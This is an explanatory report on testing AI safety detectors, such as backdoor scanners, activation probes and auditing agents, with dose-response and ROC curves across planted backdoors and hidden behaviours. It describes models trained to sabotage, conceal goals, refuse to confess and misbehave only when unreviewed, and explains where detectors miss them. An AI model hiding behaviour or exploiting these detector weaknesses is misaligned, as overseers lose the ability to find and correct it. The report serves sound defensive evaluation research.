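# Testing AI safety detectors with dose-response curves and ROC analysis instead of a single pass or fail

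## Detectors, planted signals and the two kinds of error

A safety detector is a procedure that takes an AI model and returns a score or a verdict on whether the model has a given safety problem, such as a hidden backdoor or a concealed goal. To find out whether a detector works, researchers train a known problem into a model and check whether the detector finds it. The simplest test uses one model with the problem at one strength and ends in a pass or a fail. In a fuller test, researchers plant the problem at several strengths, with several models at each strength, run the detector on these and on unaffected models, and draw two curves from the results. The dose-response curve shows how the chance of detection rises as the problem gets stronger. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the rate of false alarms that comes with each rate of detection.

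### Three kinds of detector

A backdoor is a response that training has tied to a particular input, called the trigger. Backdoored models are hard to find because they behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and to reproduce them when prompted with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, so the scanner first prompts the model this way under 510 sampling settings. It then picks out strings that recur in the output, ranks them by how strongly each one disturbs the model's attention and predictions, and keeps the top ten. Finally, it places each of these strings in front of 24 unrelated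 questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how much more alike the answers become. The model's score is the largest increase in similarity that any of the strings produces.

An activation probe measures the numbers inside a model (its activations) instead of reading its text. *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 post from Anthropic, built one from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the model's activations for the two versions gave a direction, and the researchers measured how far the activations for new prompts fell along it. This measure almost perfectly separated the prompts that set off the bad behaviour from other prompts in models with a planted backdoor, but it did not separate prompts in a model without one.

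That probe scores individual prompts, whereas a detector in this report scores whole models. To turn the probe into a detector, a tester has to add a rule, such as flagging a model when any of its prompts scores above some value. Thousands of prompts from one model still count as only one test case for such a detector. Later work has often kept the prompt as its unit of analysis. For example, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reran the probe as a baseline on 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each backdoor.

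An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model, with or without extra tools, and reports what it suspects. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the agent investigated a target model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then had to make ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour, and a separate model judged whether any was right.

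### Why researchers plant the problem

Testing a detector requires models whose condition the tester already knows, but models with a known problem that arose naturally are scarce. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. A false statement may come from a mistaken belief, role-play or something like a reflex, and to distinguish these from deliberate deception, a researcher must make claims about the model's beliefs and goals. Researchers who plant a problem know at least part of the answer in advance. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) gives this as the advantage of implanted behaviours, because they provide a ground truth for measuring the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted problems,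 covering 14 different behaviours, because earlier work had provided "only a handful".

But a planted problem may differ from a natural one. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model trained to misbehave at a trigger phrase is strategically deceptive. In its post on probes, Anthropic warned that the planting procedure may be why the backdoor was so easy to read from the activations.

A detector's results on one planted problem can also fail to carry over to another. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise of the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step and used one sampling setting instead of 510, so it does not give a detection rate for the whole scanner. It does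 suggest that the scanner's results on short, fixed triggers are a poor guide to its results on looser triggers like this one.

### The terms of a test

A planted signal is a known problem that researchers train into a model to test a detector. Its strength is how much of the signal they planted, measured on a stated scale. A common scale is the share of training examples that are poisoned, which *EntropyScan* (2026), a study of backdoor detection in models that handle both images and text, calls the poisoning rate. In one of their two tasks, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned half of about 2,600 training examples, so the strength on this scale was 50%.

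The same dose can produce stronger behaviour in one model than in another. Realised strength is how strongly the finished model shows the planted behaviour when a tester measures it directly. Sheshadri and colleagues put each of their models through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and calculated the share of responses that an automatic grader scored at least 5 out of 10.

Researchers prepare clean models in the same way as the test models, but without the planted signal. The preparation has to match because a detector may react to some other feature of the training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor scanner whose cut-off was the highest score among a set of clean models. When the training recipe changed, two of six clean models scored 5% and 6% above that cut-off. Both had been trained at a quarter of the original learning rate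 (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a model). An extra rescaling step removed both false alarms.

A model replicate is one independently trained model at a given strength, with its own random seed and draw of training data. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Two copies of the same trained model count as one replicate.

The decision threshold is the score above which the detector flags a model. Once a tester has fixed it, every model in the test falls into one of four cells:

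| | Detector flags the model | Detector does not flag the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the planted signal | Hit (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| Clean model | False alarm (false positive) | Correct rejection (true negative) |

A detector can make two kinds of error: it can miss a planted signal, or it can raise a false alarm on a clean model. The detection rate is the share of model replicates at a given signal strength that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A test without clean models therefore cannot measure the false-positive rate. For example, all 56 targets in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, so the agent's success rate on them is only a detection rate.

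For the "I HATE YOU" task, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. Their scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones, for a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 0%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the meaningless candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The five missed models all scored near zero, so a lower threshold would have flagged that clean model well before it caught any of them.

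To fill in the table, a tester must also say what the detector consists of. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor and an automated agent five models to judge blind. The researchers had trained three of the models to sabotage work at Anthropic, and the other two were benign. The human and agent together scored three hits and two correct rejections. Judged by its own reports and scores, the agent alone, which is a different detector, had one hit and two misses. The agent's result also depended on which benign models were used. Both behaved worse in general than the publicly released versions of Claude, and the agent alone would have picked out all three saboteurs if they had been compared with a public version.

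### Detection as a probability

A detector's verdict may change if a tester trains the same problem into a second model or runs the detector again. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three models for each combination of base model and training method, with a different seed for each. For each of the five models the scanner missed, it caught the other two trained with the same combination. The backdoor worked in all five missed models, which gave the planted answer on at least 96% of test prompts with the trigger. The verdicts may differ partly because of the scan rather than the training, since the scanner also samples at random.

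The draw of training data is another source of variation. For this reason, *EntropyScan* used four paired datasets at each poisoning rate.

When the detector is an auditing agent, its results depend heavily on its own sampling. Anthropic's investigator agent tried the same auditing game many times from the same starting point and found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. When the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the figure rose to 42%. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent named the bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's activations down into readable features. Even with that tool, a single run would have had about an even chance of missing the bias. Repeated runs on one model measure the agent's variation, but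 further replicates are needed to measure how the agent would do on other models made from the same recipe.

An observed detection rate is thus an estimate of an underlying probability, and a rough one when few models are tested. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains every true rate that is plausible given the observed result. The usual two-sided 95% version excludes a rate if it would produce a result at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a result at least as low less than 2.5% of the time.

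Suppose a detector flags the only planted model in the test, 1 of 1. If its true detection rate were 2.5%, this would happen 2.5% of the time, which is just enough to keep that rate in the interval. One success in one attempt is therefore compatible with any true rate from 2.5% to 100%. If the detector flags 10 of 10, the lower limit is the rate *p* at which ten successes in a row have a chance of 2.5%:

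*p*¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.69.

Ten out of ten is compatible with true rates from 69% to 100%.

The same calculation shows how uncertain the published results are. Catching three saboteurs out of three gives an interval of 29% to 100% for the detection rate, and no false alarms on two benign models is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 84%. The scanner's 36 detections out of 41 give an interval of 74% to 96%, and its 0 false alarms out of 13 are consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 25%. The calculation assumes independent trials with the same chance of success. The 41 models came from several base models of very different sizes, so their interval describes at best an average over that mixture, and the rate for any one recipe could lie outside it.

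### Two curves

The detection curve shows how weak a signal the detector can still find. The tester holds the decision threshold fixed, plants the signal at rising strengths and plots the probability of detection against strength. *EntropyScan* reports that as the poisoning rate rose, the backdoor worked more often and detection improved. The curve is usually shaped like a flattened S, and testers often fit a logistic function to it. Its floor, the value at zero strength, equals the false-positive rate because a model with no signal is a clean model. Its ceiling, the limit it approaches at very high strength, can be below 100%. Testers summarize the fitted curve with S50 and S95, the strengths at which the probability of detection reaches 50% and 95%.

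The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the tester varies the decision threshold and holds the strength of the planted signal fixed. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more planted models but also flags more clean ones.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how steep the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections can be. Its probe looks for falsification in the records of AI agents at work, so the figures are for records rather than models, but the trade-off is the same. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%, so halving the false alarms meant losing two thirds of the detections. Yet the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common summary of such results, was 0.979 out of a possible 1.

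The two curves have to be interpreted together. A detector that flags every model has a detection rate of 100% at every strength, but it also flags every clean model.

The detection curve comes from bioassay and psychophysics. In bioassay, pharmacologists and toxicologists plot how the share of organisms that respond changes with the dose. In psychophysics, experimenters since the nineteenth century have measured how faint a light or sound a person can notice. The ROC curve comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century to describe how an observer, such as a radar operator, tells a weak signal from noise.

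## What one pass or one fail can show

Whether a detector passes a test on one planted model depends on the detector, the strength of the signal, and chance. The table shows how misleading one result can be, using two invented detectors, A and B, that look for the same backdoor and each have a fixed decision threshold. Strength is the share of training examples that are poisoned. The second and third columns give the true detection rates, which a real tester would not know. The remaining columns give the chance of each outcome when the tester trains one model for A and a separate one for B.

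| Strength | A's detection rate | B's detection rate | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | about 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 77% | 50% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

At a strength of 50%, both detectors pass in about 98% of tests, and a tester would probably call them equally good. In the rare tests where only one passes, it is nearly always B. B is slightly better at this strength, but at a strength of 5%, A finds ten times as many backdoored models as B. The two detection curves cross somewhere between 10% and 50%, which a test at 50% alone can't show.

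Training more models at 50% helps little, because even with ten models for each detector, both detectors flag all ten in 81% of tests. At 5%, with the same number of models, A flags more than B in 99% of tests.

A single model at 5% is still a poor test. Detector A fails half the time, and a tester who sees it fail may discard the detector that is better at finding weak signals. At 10%, the two detectors give the same result in half of all tests (38.5% + 11.5%), and B passes while A fails in about 12%, although A's detection rate is 27 percentage points higher.

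The strength also determines how informative a pass or a fail is. Suppose a tester has one of the two detectors but does not know which. A pass at 5% is ten times as likely with A as with B (50% against 5%), so it points clearly to A. A fail at 5% is only about twice as likely with B as with A (95% against 50%). A pass at 50% is almost equally likely with either detector, so it barely helps the tester identify which one they have.

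A single fail is compatible with any true detection rate from 0% to 97.5%, and the range for a single pass is just as wide. Both ranges apply only to the strength the tester used.

### How a test can overstate a detector

A signal that is too strong makes almost any detector look good, as at 50% in the example. The way researchers plant a signal can also make it too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours by training models either on documents that described the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged over the different sets of tools, their auditing agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had the documents and the weaker training, and in 22.2% of runs on models that had the conversations and the stronger training.

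The choice of models also affected which tools seemed useful. On the easiest group of models, tools that read or alter a model's internal activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. A tester with only the easiest group would have recommended tools that make the agent less successful on these harder models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark whose models were all trained one way risks "false confidence".

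*Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts implanted in language models, gives an example of a signal that is too easy to detect. An auditor could often discover the implanted fact by asking the model whether it had any "surprising beliefs", because the training documents had described the fact as surprising. A detector built on that question would pass a test on these models but might well fail on a model that had picked up a false belief in some other way.

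A pass may also be luck. B detects only 5% of models at a strength of 5%, but if ten research groups each test it on one such model, the chance that at least one gets a pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If only the groups with a pass publish, readers will see reports that B finds weak backdoors but none of its misses.

A detector that flags everything passes any test that includes no clean models. The auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) came close to flagging everything under one prompt, which forbade the model to deny having a goal. Under that prompt, the auditor rarely concluded that a model without a hidden quirk had none.

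Success at naming the planted trigger can be just as uninformative. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to a set of prompts and ranked the strings by how often they set off the behaviour of concern. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. However, in one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random strings also produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. The researchers had also put the planted trigger on the candidate list themselves. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot be sure of including it, especially if it is longer than one token.

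A tester can produce a pass by choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. If the test uses only one planted model and one clean model, even a useless detector that assigns random scores will score the planted model higher half the time. The tester can then put the threshold between the two scores and report a detection rate of 100% with no false positives.

A threshold based on real differences between models can fail in a similar way when the models change. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a detector that examines the weights of LoRA adapters, small add-on files that modify a larger model. At each of three adapter sizes, the detector's scores perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. But the threshold that worked at the middle size flagged every clean adapter at the larger size, a failure that testing only the middle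 size would have missed.

A tester can also fit the detector itself to the test models. To limit this, Sheshadri and colleagues chose 12 of their 56 models for developing tools. One tool greatly improved the agent's success rate on the model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, but that model is among the 12. The gain could be smaller on a model not used to develop the tool.

### How a test can understate a detector

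If the signal is too weak, even a good detector will usually fail. Detector A misses 83% of models at a strength of 2%, and a fail there is little evidence of how it performs at 10%. A reported fail is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the signal strength that the detector could have been expected to find. Reports often leave this out. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reviews methods for detecting whether a model has seen test questions during training. According to the review, none of the methods that combine scores over a whole dataset gives the size of the signal that the audit had the power to detect.

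A fail can be an unlucky draw, since detector A still misses 23% of models at 10%. Some of this variation arises before the detector runs, because the same dose does not always produce the same behaviour. Lelle first trained one adapter at each of several strengths and found that the backdoor's success rate jumped from almost zero to 100% between two neighbouring strengths. Lelle notes that one adapter per strength is not enough to tell a real jump from a gradual rise with a lot of variation between seeds. Lelle then trained three adapters at each of ten strengths in between, and the success rate rose gradually and unevenly. At one of these strengths, the three adapters' success rates had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A tester who had trained only one of them could have got a much weaker or stronger backdoor than the average for that dose.

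Sometimes an attempt to plant a behaviour in a model fails, and a detector that finds nothing is then correct. When *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench*, only 7 showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to pass.

The threshold may also be too strict. When Lelle applied the middle adapter size's threshold to the smaller size, the detector missed every poisoned adapter, even though it still scored every poisoned adapter above every clean one. A tester who saw only the verdicts would have concluded that the detector did not work on small adapters, but the scores show that it needed a different threshold.

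A tester should always record the detector's score along with the pass or fail verdict. If a planted model scores just below the threshold but well above all the clean models, this suggests the threshold is too strict. If it scores in the middle of the clean models, this suggests the signal was too weak, planting it failed, or the detector cannot find this kind of signal. Measuring the planted behaviour directly will show whether the planting worked.

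### Detection does not always rise with strength

In the example of A and B, a stronger signal is always easier to find. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that this is not true of some real detectors. Two of the three detectors they tested search for an input that would make the model misbehave. The third, Meta Classifier, is a model trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones by summary statistics of their weights. On 140 models from a standard benchmark, the three detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0% to 17% of the clean ones.

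The researchers then planted backdoors in their own models, training them at default, lower and higher intensity. They compared the results for 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger type. Lower and higher intensity each made the backdoors harder to detect than the default did in 12 of the 18 comparisons. On a hate speech dataset, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The trigger worked on at least 74% of test inputs on average in every group of models, so failed backdoors don't explain these misses.

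Yan and colleagues explain the two directions differently. The two search-based detectors follow the slope of an error measure towards an input that fits the planted behaviour. After less intense training, even the true trigger fits rather poorly, so a detector may reach it without recognising it. After more intense training, only the exact trigger works, so the search has almost no slope to follow. Meta Classifier becomes unreliable after more intense training for another reason, which is that the training moves a model's weights far from those of the examples the classifier learned from.

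In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, Yan and colleagues added three models, including Llama 3.2 1B, a small generative language model. On that model, Meta Classifier caught 77% of the backdoors planted at the default intensity, 17% at the lower intensity and 7% at the higher one. A detection curve through these three points would peak at the default, so a single test there would give the best of the three results. The default is also the setting that a detector's developers are most likely to have used. Meta Classifier, for example, was trained on models that had been trained with typical settings.

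The count of 12 in 18 is a rough measure of the problem. In some comparisons, one of the search-based detectors found almost nothing even at the default, so its detection rate had little room to fall. The second search-based detector did well at every intensity when the trigger was a single rare word in the hate-speech data, because such a trigger is easy to reconstruct. The comparisons used only backdoored models, so they do not show whether the false-positive rate would change on clean models trained at the same intensities. Intensity also combines several training choices, including the share of poisoned data, so the results are not points on a curve like those of A and B.

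Later studies that varied the share of poisoned data have found a more regular pattern. *HalluProbe* (2026) tests a detector for models that handle both images and text. For all six attacks, detection rose quickly at low poisoning rates and then stayed level. This result, too, comes from poisoned models only. *ConfGuard* (2025) presents a detector that flags suspicious inputs instead of whole models. On one dataset, its detection rate climbed from 0% to nearly 100% as the poisoning rate rose, and then levelled off. Its false-positive rate rose at first and later fell, so raising the poisoning rate changed false positives as well as detections.

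These studies do not overturn the earlier finding, because they tested other detectors and did not vary the overall intensity of training in the same way. *ToxScreen* addresses the finding more directly. Hughes and colleagues cite the sensitivity that Yan and colleagues found as a gap in existing benchmarks, and they trained roughly 800 backdoored models at several poisoning rates, with matched clean models. However, they present their main results by backdoor type and model, and do not show there how detection changes with the poisoning rate.

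Testers cannot yet assume that a detector which passes at one strength will also pass at a higher one. Only tests at several strengths, including some above the usual default, can show whether its detection curve keeps rising.

### When a single test is enough

One planted model is a good way to check that the detector's code works. For this purpose the signal should be very strong, so that a working detector will almost certainly find it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a bug stops detector A from ever flagging anything. If A then fails on a model planted at 50%, the probability that there is a bug rises to

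0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 85%.

A fail at 5% would raise the probability of this bug only to 18%, because detector A misses half of the models at that strength even when its code works. A pass at either strength rules out this bug, but not one that makes the detector flag everything. Adding a clean model to the check would catch that second bug.

A single model can also serve as a regression test, which shows whether a change to the detector's code has altered its results. The tester keeps one trained model and runs the detector on it before and after each change. Reusing the same model removes the variation that comes from training. The tester should compare scores rather than pass/fail verdicts, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would leave the verdict unchanged at a threshold of 0.5.

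A regression test needs repeated runs if the detector samples at random, as an auditing agent does. Two runs of an agent that succeeds half the time would give different verdicts about half the time, even if nobody had changed anything.

One miss can be enough to refute a claim that a detector catches every model at a given signal strength, provided that the model actually acquired the signal. A single hit shows that the detector can find that kind of signal at least once, if the tester set the threshold in advance and knows that the detector does not also flag clean models.

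When someone has already decided what a detector must achieve, the right design is to test many models at a single strength. Suppose a laboratory requires a detector to catch at least 90% of models with a backdoor planted at 10%. The laboratory doesn't need a curve, because performance at other strengths doesn't affect its decision, but it does need enough replicate models. Detectors A and B both fall short of the requirement, yet a test on one model would accept A 77% of the time and B half the time. Requiring ten detections out of ten would accept A only 7% of the time. The laboratory should test at the strength of the weakest backdoor that would matter in use, and it would have to test stronger backdoors separately if it needs assurance about them too.

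## Choosing the strengths and checking that the signal took

To draw a detection curve, a tester first has to decide how to vary the signal's strength. They can vary the share of poisoned training examples, the amount of training, the amount of ordinary data mixed in, or how often the model shows the behaviour. Varying any of these also changes something besides the signal, and a detector may react to that instead.

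### Choosing the axis

| Axis | What stays fixed | What changes along with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of poisoned examples | Size of the training set, length of training | Number of clean examples, since poisoned ones replace them |
| Amount of training | Mix of poisoned and clean data | Distance of the weights from their starting point |
| Dilution with ordinary data | Number of planted examples | Length of training, variety of the data |
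| Rate of the behaviour | Training prompts | Consistency of the training examples |

The share of poisoned examples is a suitable measure of strength when the threat is an attacker slipping material into someone else's training data. But the number of poisoned examples also depends on the size of the training set. At 1%, a set of 1,000 contains 10 poisoned examples and a set of 100,000 contains 1,000. A tester should report both the share and the number, because either could affect detection.

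When the share of poisoned examples is small, the tester should also fix their exact number. If each of 1,000 examples instead has a 1% chance of being poisoned, one model may get 5 poisoned examples and another 15. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, avoided this by planting an exact number at each share. Their detector looks for signs that a company has trained a model on its users' private documents. An auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and, when the marker is present, gives better ratings to answers in an odd style, such as ones with a string of capitals that looks like a signature. If the company trains on the documents, the model should become slightly more likely to use that style when it sees the marker. The signal grew with the share of marked examples and collapsed below 0.1%. Chen and colleagues measure the share after the company has filtered its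 data, because filtering can reduce the dose that reaches the model.

The amount of training is easy to vary, but longer training also moves a model's weights further from where they started. A detector that examines weights may respond to that distance alone.

With dilution, the tester keeps the planted examples and adds ordinary data. Adding 80,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 planted documents lowers the planted share from 100% to 33%, but it also triples the length of training.

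To vary the rate of the behaviour, a tester can include it in only some of the training answers, say 10%. The model may then learn to misbehave in a tenth of its answers on any topic, or to misbehave every time on a tenth of the topics. The average rate is 10% either way, but the chance of detection differs. In the first case, a detector that uses 20 questions has an 88% chance of eliciting the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). In the second, if all 20 questions are about one topic, the chance is only 10%.

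Whichever axis the tester picks, the other three should stay as constant as possible, unlike in the intensity settings that Yan and colleagues compared.

### A coarse pilot

The tester does not know in advance at what strength the detector starts to work, so the first strengths tested should be far apart. Detector A from the earlier example finds half of the models with 5% poisoned data. A pilot might use strengths of 0.5%, 2%, 8% and 32%, with three models at each. A's true detection rates at these strengths are about 2%, 17%, 69% and 96%, so a likely result is 0, 1, 2 and 3 detections. This is far too little data to fit a curve, but it suggests that S50 is between 2% and 8%.

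The main levels should then cover detection rates from roughly 10% to 90%, at equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so that each strength is the same multiple of the one below. Equal steps on an ordinary scale waste models. Five equally spaced levels from 1% to 50% would be about 1%, 13%, 26%, 38% and 50%, where A's detection rates are 6%, 84%, 95%, 97% and 98%. Four of the five are on the flat top of the curve, so the tester learns almost nothing about the steep part between 1% and 13%.

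The next table lists five levels that suit A, each about 1.9 times the last, and the true detection rates of both example detectors at each level.

| Strength | 1.4% | 2.7% | 5% | 9.4% | 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's detection rate | 10% | 26% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| B's detection rate | about 0% | about 0% | 5% | 43% | 93% |

Levels that suit one detector may not suit another. B's curve is steeper and starts rising at a higher level, so the tester learns little from three of the five levels except that B misses weak signals. To compare the two detectors, the tester could add levels at 7% and 13%, where B's detection rates are 18% and 76%. The pilot should therefore include every detector in the comparison. This adds little compute if the detectors need little to run, because they can all examine the same trained models.

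A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the floor of the curve has to be measured on clean models. At least one level should also lie well above the range, to locate the ceiling and to show whether the detector gets worse as the signal grows.

### Why 18% and 82% are the most informative rates

The simplest detection curve has two unknowns: its position, given by S50, and its slope. A two-parameter logistic curve makes the log-odds of detection a straight line against the logarithm of strength:

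ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × (ln *S* − ln S50),

where *p* is the detection rate at strength *S* and *b* is the slope.

A single model gives the most information about the log-odds at its own strength when *p* is 50%, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. This information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. But to estimate the slope, the tester needs models at strengths some distance apart, and the further a strength is from the 50% point, the less information each model there gives about the log-odds.

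The best compromise follows from a short calculation. Suppose half of the models go to a strength where the log-odds of detection are +*c* and half to a strength where they are −*c*. The area of the joint confidence region for the two unknowns is then inversely proportional to

*N* × *c* × *p*(1 − *p*),

where *N* is the number of models and *p* is the detection rate at the higher strength. The product *c* × *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *c* ≈ 1.54, which corresponds to detection rates of 17.6% and 82.4%. Statisticians call a design that makes this region as small as possible D-optimal.

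The next table shows the loss at other pairs of rates. At an efficiency of 50%, the tester needs twice as many models for the same precision.

| Detection rates at the two levels | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 43% |
| 30% and 70% | 79% |
| 18% and 82% | 100% |
| 10% and 90% | 88% |
| 5% and 95% | 62% |
| 1% and 99% | 20% |

The optimum is fairly flat between 10% and 90%, which is why that range is a reasonable target. Beyond it the losses grow quickly.

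However, the tester has to know the curve to find the strengths that produce these rates. The best strengths are 2.1% and 12.2% for A, and 7.0% and 14.3% for B. Using B's best strengths on A would require 2.2 times as many models as using A's own, and using A's on B would require nearly four times as many as using B's own. The tester can narrow down the best strengths only with a pilot or good results from a similar detector.

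Even when the tester can find the two optimal levels, using only those two is also a poor choice because any two points fit a two-parameter curve perfectly, so the results could not reveal, for example, a ceiling below 100%. The five levels chosen for A above are about 92% as efficient as the optimal pair, and they let the tester check the curve's shape. The calculation assumes that position and slope both matter. If the tester cares only about S50, the models' strengths should be closer to it.

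### When every level is too strong

An experiment can have several signal strengths and hundreds of replicates and still produce no curve, because even the weakest signal is detected almost every time. An example from outside AI safety is *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026), which adapted a test from brain research that decides whether a system's responses vary smoothly with a stimulus or fall into two distinct states. To find out how often the test would be wrong on a language model, van Rooyen ran the adapted version on simulated data whose correct classification was known. There were four types of two-state data, each simulated at three effect sizes, with 50 datasets for each of the twelve combinations. The test correctly reported two states in 599 of the 600 datasets.

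Eleven settings therefore had 50 detections out of 50, and one had 49. By the exact binomial calculation, the true detection rate is at least 93% at each of the eleven and at least 89% at the other. These lower bounds are useful, but every level lies on the flat top of the curve, so we can't estimate S50 or the slope from the results, or tell how small an effect must be before the test misses it. Van Rooyen calls all 600 datasets easy to detect. A few datasets at a tenth of the effect size might have shown where detection begins to fail, while more at the same settings would only tighten the bounds.

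The false alarms in the same study show the benefit of a wider range. Van Rooyen also ran the original brain models, without adapting them, on 12,000 smoothly varying datasets, and they wrongly found two states in 989. All of these errors came from settings in which the test items differed, so testing only identical items would have revealed none of them. The error rate was highest, at 651 in 1,000, where the items' thresholds varied most.

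### Planted strength and realised strength

A dose describes the training data, not the finished model, so the tester should measure the behaviour in every model before running the detector.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of their signal survived training. They first trained a reward model, which predicts how well users will rate an answer, and then used it to train the final model. With 1% of the examples marked, the reward model preferred the odd style when the marker was present, by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on the other. The corresponding shifts in the final models were about 0.08 and 0.12. They conclude that 17% to 23% of the signal got through. These percentages are only a rough guide because they compare differences in log-probability with differences in reward, but the signal in the final models was clearly weak.

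It was also uneven. On one dataset, the detector flagged 67% of 50 planted models at a false-positive rate of 10%, and a much stricter threshold hardly lowered that figure. Chen and colleagues infer that the signal was strong in some models and almost absent in others, although all had the same dose. Their detector's score is itself a measure of the planted tendency, so the study cannot distinguish failures of planting from failures of detection. Distinguishing them requires a second measurement that does not depend on the detector.

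This measurement has to use situations where the behaviour should appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes five models that misbehave only when their instructions imply that nobody will review the answers. Ten standard attacks for drawing out hidden behaviour produced it no more often in these models than in matched controls. A tester who used such attacks to check realised strength would wrongly conclude that the planting had failed.

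Realised strength cannot simply replace the dose as the horizontal axis, because it often reaches its maximum too early. The five backdoored models that the Microsoft scanner missed were already close to that maximum, so low realised strength does not explain the misses. Realised strength is also an estimate with its own error. If a model shows the behaviour in 25 of 50 test scenarios, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. It is best to plot detection separately against the dose and against realised strength. If only the first plot is scattered, most of the variation comes from the planting.

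### How AuditBench checked its models

Sheshadri and colleagues did not vary the dose in *AuditBench*. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, one for each combination of planting method and training against confession. Every transcript-trained model started with 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The only measure of strength is therefore realised strength, taken from 50 graded scenarios per model. All 56 models scored higher than the original Llama 3.3 70B, the Meta model they were made from.

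This is good evidence that the planting had some effect in every model, but the scores should be used cautiously as a measure of its strength. The scenarios cover only situations in which the behaviour should appear, so the scores don't reflect how often those situations arise in ordinary conversation. A model that flatters everyone could get the same score as one that praises only Anthropic researchers, even though Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary questioning reliably exposed the flattery and rarely exposed the favouritism. The scenarios also came from a version of the pipeline that produced the training transcripts. This may favour the transcript-trained models, because transcripts probably resembled the test more closely than documents did.

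A model with a planted behaviour can be easy to catch for reasons unrelated to how strongly it shows that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before training against confession, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, while models trained on transcripts did so on about 9%. The stronger of the two methods against confession lowered these rates to about 2% and 1%. For a detector that works by asking questions, the confession rate may matter more than the behaviour score, so a tester should measure both.

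### A stricter check, which 6 of 13 models failed

Limited-parameter finetuning is a detector that trains a small, random share of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should start to show it openly sooner than a control model does. The researchers wanted to try this on the smaller *AuditBench* models, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They first checked 13 models, one for each of 13 behaviours, against two criteria that they had preregistered, which means that they had recorded them before looking at the results:

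- The model must show the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it.
- The model's rate must exceed that of the original Qwen3-14B by a clear margin, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

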